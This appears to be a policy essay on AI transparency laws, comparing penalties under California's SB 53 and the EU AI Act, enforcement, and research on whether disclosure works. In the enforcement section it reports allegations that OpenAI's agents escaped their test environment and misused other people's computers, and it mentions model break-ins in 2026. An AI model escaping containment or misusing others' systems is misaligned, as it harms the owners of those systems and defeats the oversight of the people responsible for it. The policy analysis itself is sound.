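SB 53 does not require outside assessors, and no agency has to compare a company's release reports with the underlying test records. A company that reported only the best of five test runs would probably not be caught unless someone complained.

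Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify" and accept that verification needs to improve. Their report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The first of these recommendations will be difficult to carry out, because an inspectorate needs staff who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies that make them. For example, since working on the report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a young field with few experts, and nothing suggests that they affected the report.

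California could start with spot checks. If large developers published ten release reports a year, the state could choose two at random and demand every test run behind them. A company planning to leave four bad runs out of one report would then face a 20 per cent chance of having to hand them over, and whether that deterred it would depend on the penalty.

### What a false disclosure could cost

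For a company that earns $500 million a year, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $15 million. (The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million makes little difference at this size.)

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, California's maximum penalty would still be $1 million, or 0.002 per cent of revenue, while the EU's would be $1.5 billion.

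Suppose this larger company expects to make an extra $100 million by releasing a model now instead of waiting for better safeguards, and an honest report would force it to wait. If regulators check one report in five and always catch a false one, the expected fine is $200,000 under SB 53 and up to $300 million in Europe. A company that considered only the money would lie in California, even if the European fine was enough to keep it honest there. A court might count more than one violation, but it would have to count 500 before the expected fine in California matched the gain.

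This comparison overstates the deterrent in the EU, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. It also understates the deterrent in California, because a company caught lying about safety may lose customers and staff, and may face lawsuits under other laws, in addition to being fined.

### Enforcement so far

OpenAI faces such a lawsuit in California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company at the end of September 2026 in an investigation that began with the Hugging Face break-in (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued in November, accusing the company of misleading the public as well as endangering it (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

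The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The court has not yet decided whether any of this is true or unlawful.

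The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. That fits state officials' view that the break-in was not a reportable incident as SB 53 defines one. The case also shows the value of legal powers, because OpenAI can't simply ignore a subpoena, whereas Anthropic could refuse METR's requests and lose only goodwill.

In Europe, the AI Office has begun by formally requesting information. The AI Act also lets the European Commission conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models and demand access to them, including their source code. These inspection powers are stronger than any in SB 53, but they took effect only in August 2026. The fine on X came under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

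### Restaurant grades and toxic chemicals

Even a true and complete disclosure may change nothing. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, where disclosure laws have existed for decades. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 such policies, including rules on company accounts, food labels and pollution. They found that disclosure works only if people take in the information and change what they do, and the organisation that disclosed it notices and improves in response. This happens most reliably when the information fits into decisions that people already make.

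One of their successes was the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants began displaying in 1998. A diner sees an A or a C in the window while choosing where to eat, understands it at once and can walk to the restaurant next door. The owner of the restaurant with the C notices the empty tables and knows that a cleaner kitchen would bring a better grade.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20 per cent, a result that many advocates of disclosure have cited. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began. Admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their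 grading. (Daniel Ho now sits on the Transparency Index's advisory board.) Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but these findings largely undermine the best-known evidence that grades made people healthier.

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Few residents read the figures, but journalists and campaigners used them to rank the worst polluters, and the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. Total reported releases fell by nearly half over the next decade or so, though factories estimate many of their own figures, so actual releases may have fallen by less. The example still shows that disclosure can put pressure on a company even if most of the public never looks at it, provided that the figures are comparable and someone publicises them.

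### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, think lawmakers should largely give up on disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it fails so consistently, in areas from mortgages to medical consent, that better drafting will not fix it. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. Most people don't want to study a complicated decision that closely, and each new notice leaves less attention for the others. Disclosure laws stay popular because they seem to cost little and almost nobody opposes them.

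Losses at each step compound. Suppose 30 per cent of customers read a notice, half of those understand it, and a third of those can act on it. That leaves only about 5 per cent of customers (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.05).

Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing mainly about disclosures to consumers, patients and borrowers, and their argument is much weaker for documents with expert readers. A technical report doesn't have to be understood by most of its readers, as a consumer notice does, because one researcher who finds a flaw can alert a regulator or a newspaper. If 20 researchers read a release report and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. However, the researchers must have enough information to find the flaw, and somebody must be willing to act on the warning.

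This is a good reason to give ordinary people few, short notices and to put most of the effort into disclosures for specialists. It also supports Shen and colleagues' recommendation to write training-data disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities.

### Transparency washing

A more hostile criticism is that companies want disclosure laws because such laws protect them. In *"Transparency Washing" in the Digital Age*, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute (2021) argues that technology companies promote openness about their procedures to draw attention away from more fundamental questions about their power. For example, a company might publish a detailed account of how it tests its models to avoid an argument about whether it should be building them at all. Hartzog and colleagues make a similar case against AI "half measures".

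The charge has some support. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Gyges goes further, writing that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

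Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but takes a more favourable view of the August one in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finding that it contained a lot of new information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. A company that only wanted to look open would be unlikely to volunteer its own mistakes. But this view assumes that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst of it, which an outside reader cannot confirm.

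Even an honest disclosure can do the harm that Zalnieriute describes if legislators treat it as enough. This has not happened so far in the United States. Illinois added compulsory audits to its version of SB 53, California's governor has recommended baseline safety standards, and Anthropic now asks for more than disclosure. Disclosure laws may deserve some of the credit, but the break-ins of 2026 probably did more to change minds than any published framework.

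### Whether AI rules meet the conditions

AI disclosures have little in common with a grade in a restaurant window. Most are long, few are comparable, and many readers have no alternative product or no power to respond:

| Disclosure | Who could act on it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI scored a job application | The applicant, by asking for a review | The EU duty does not apply until December 2027 |
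| Training-data summary | Copyright holders and journalists | The summary is too general to show whether a company used a particular work |
| Safety framework | Regulators, journalists and the company's own staff | The company can weaken its promises |
| Release report | Business customers and researchers | Companies run different tests, so readers can't easily compare the results |
| Incident report in California | State officials | Other developers with the same fault may never hear of it |

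Business customers are the group best able to act on disclosures. A bank choosing between three models can demand documentation, employ someone who understands it and buy from another company if it isn't satisfied. In the Transparency Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the others for disclosing what went into their models. This suggests that companies disclose more when the people asking can refuse to buy. The evidence is weak, however, because there are only four such companies, and IBM, one of the four, may care more about openness than its rivals do.

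In 2024, companies responded to the Index by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They disclosed more, but did not necessarily change how they built or tested their models. Participation dropped the next year, which suggests that embarrassment motivates companies only for a while. A law that required the same information from every company, in the same format, would not depend on their willingness to take part.

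Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. This is the best candidate for a real change in conduct. Public attention probably contributed, but the companies also had their own reasons to worry about models that break into other people's systems. Without internal training records like those METR saw at Anthropic but could not fully publish, outsiders cannot yet separate the two influences or measure how much either company slowed down.
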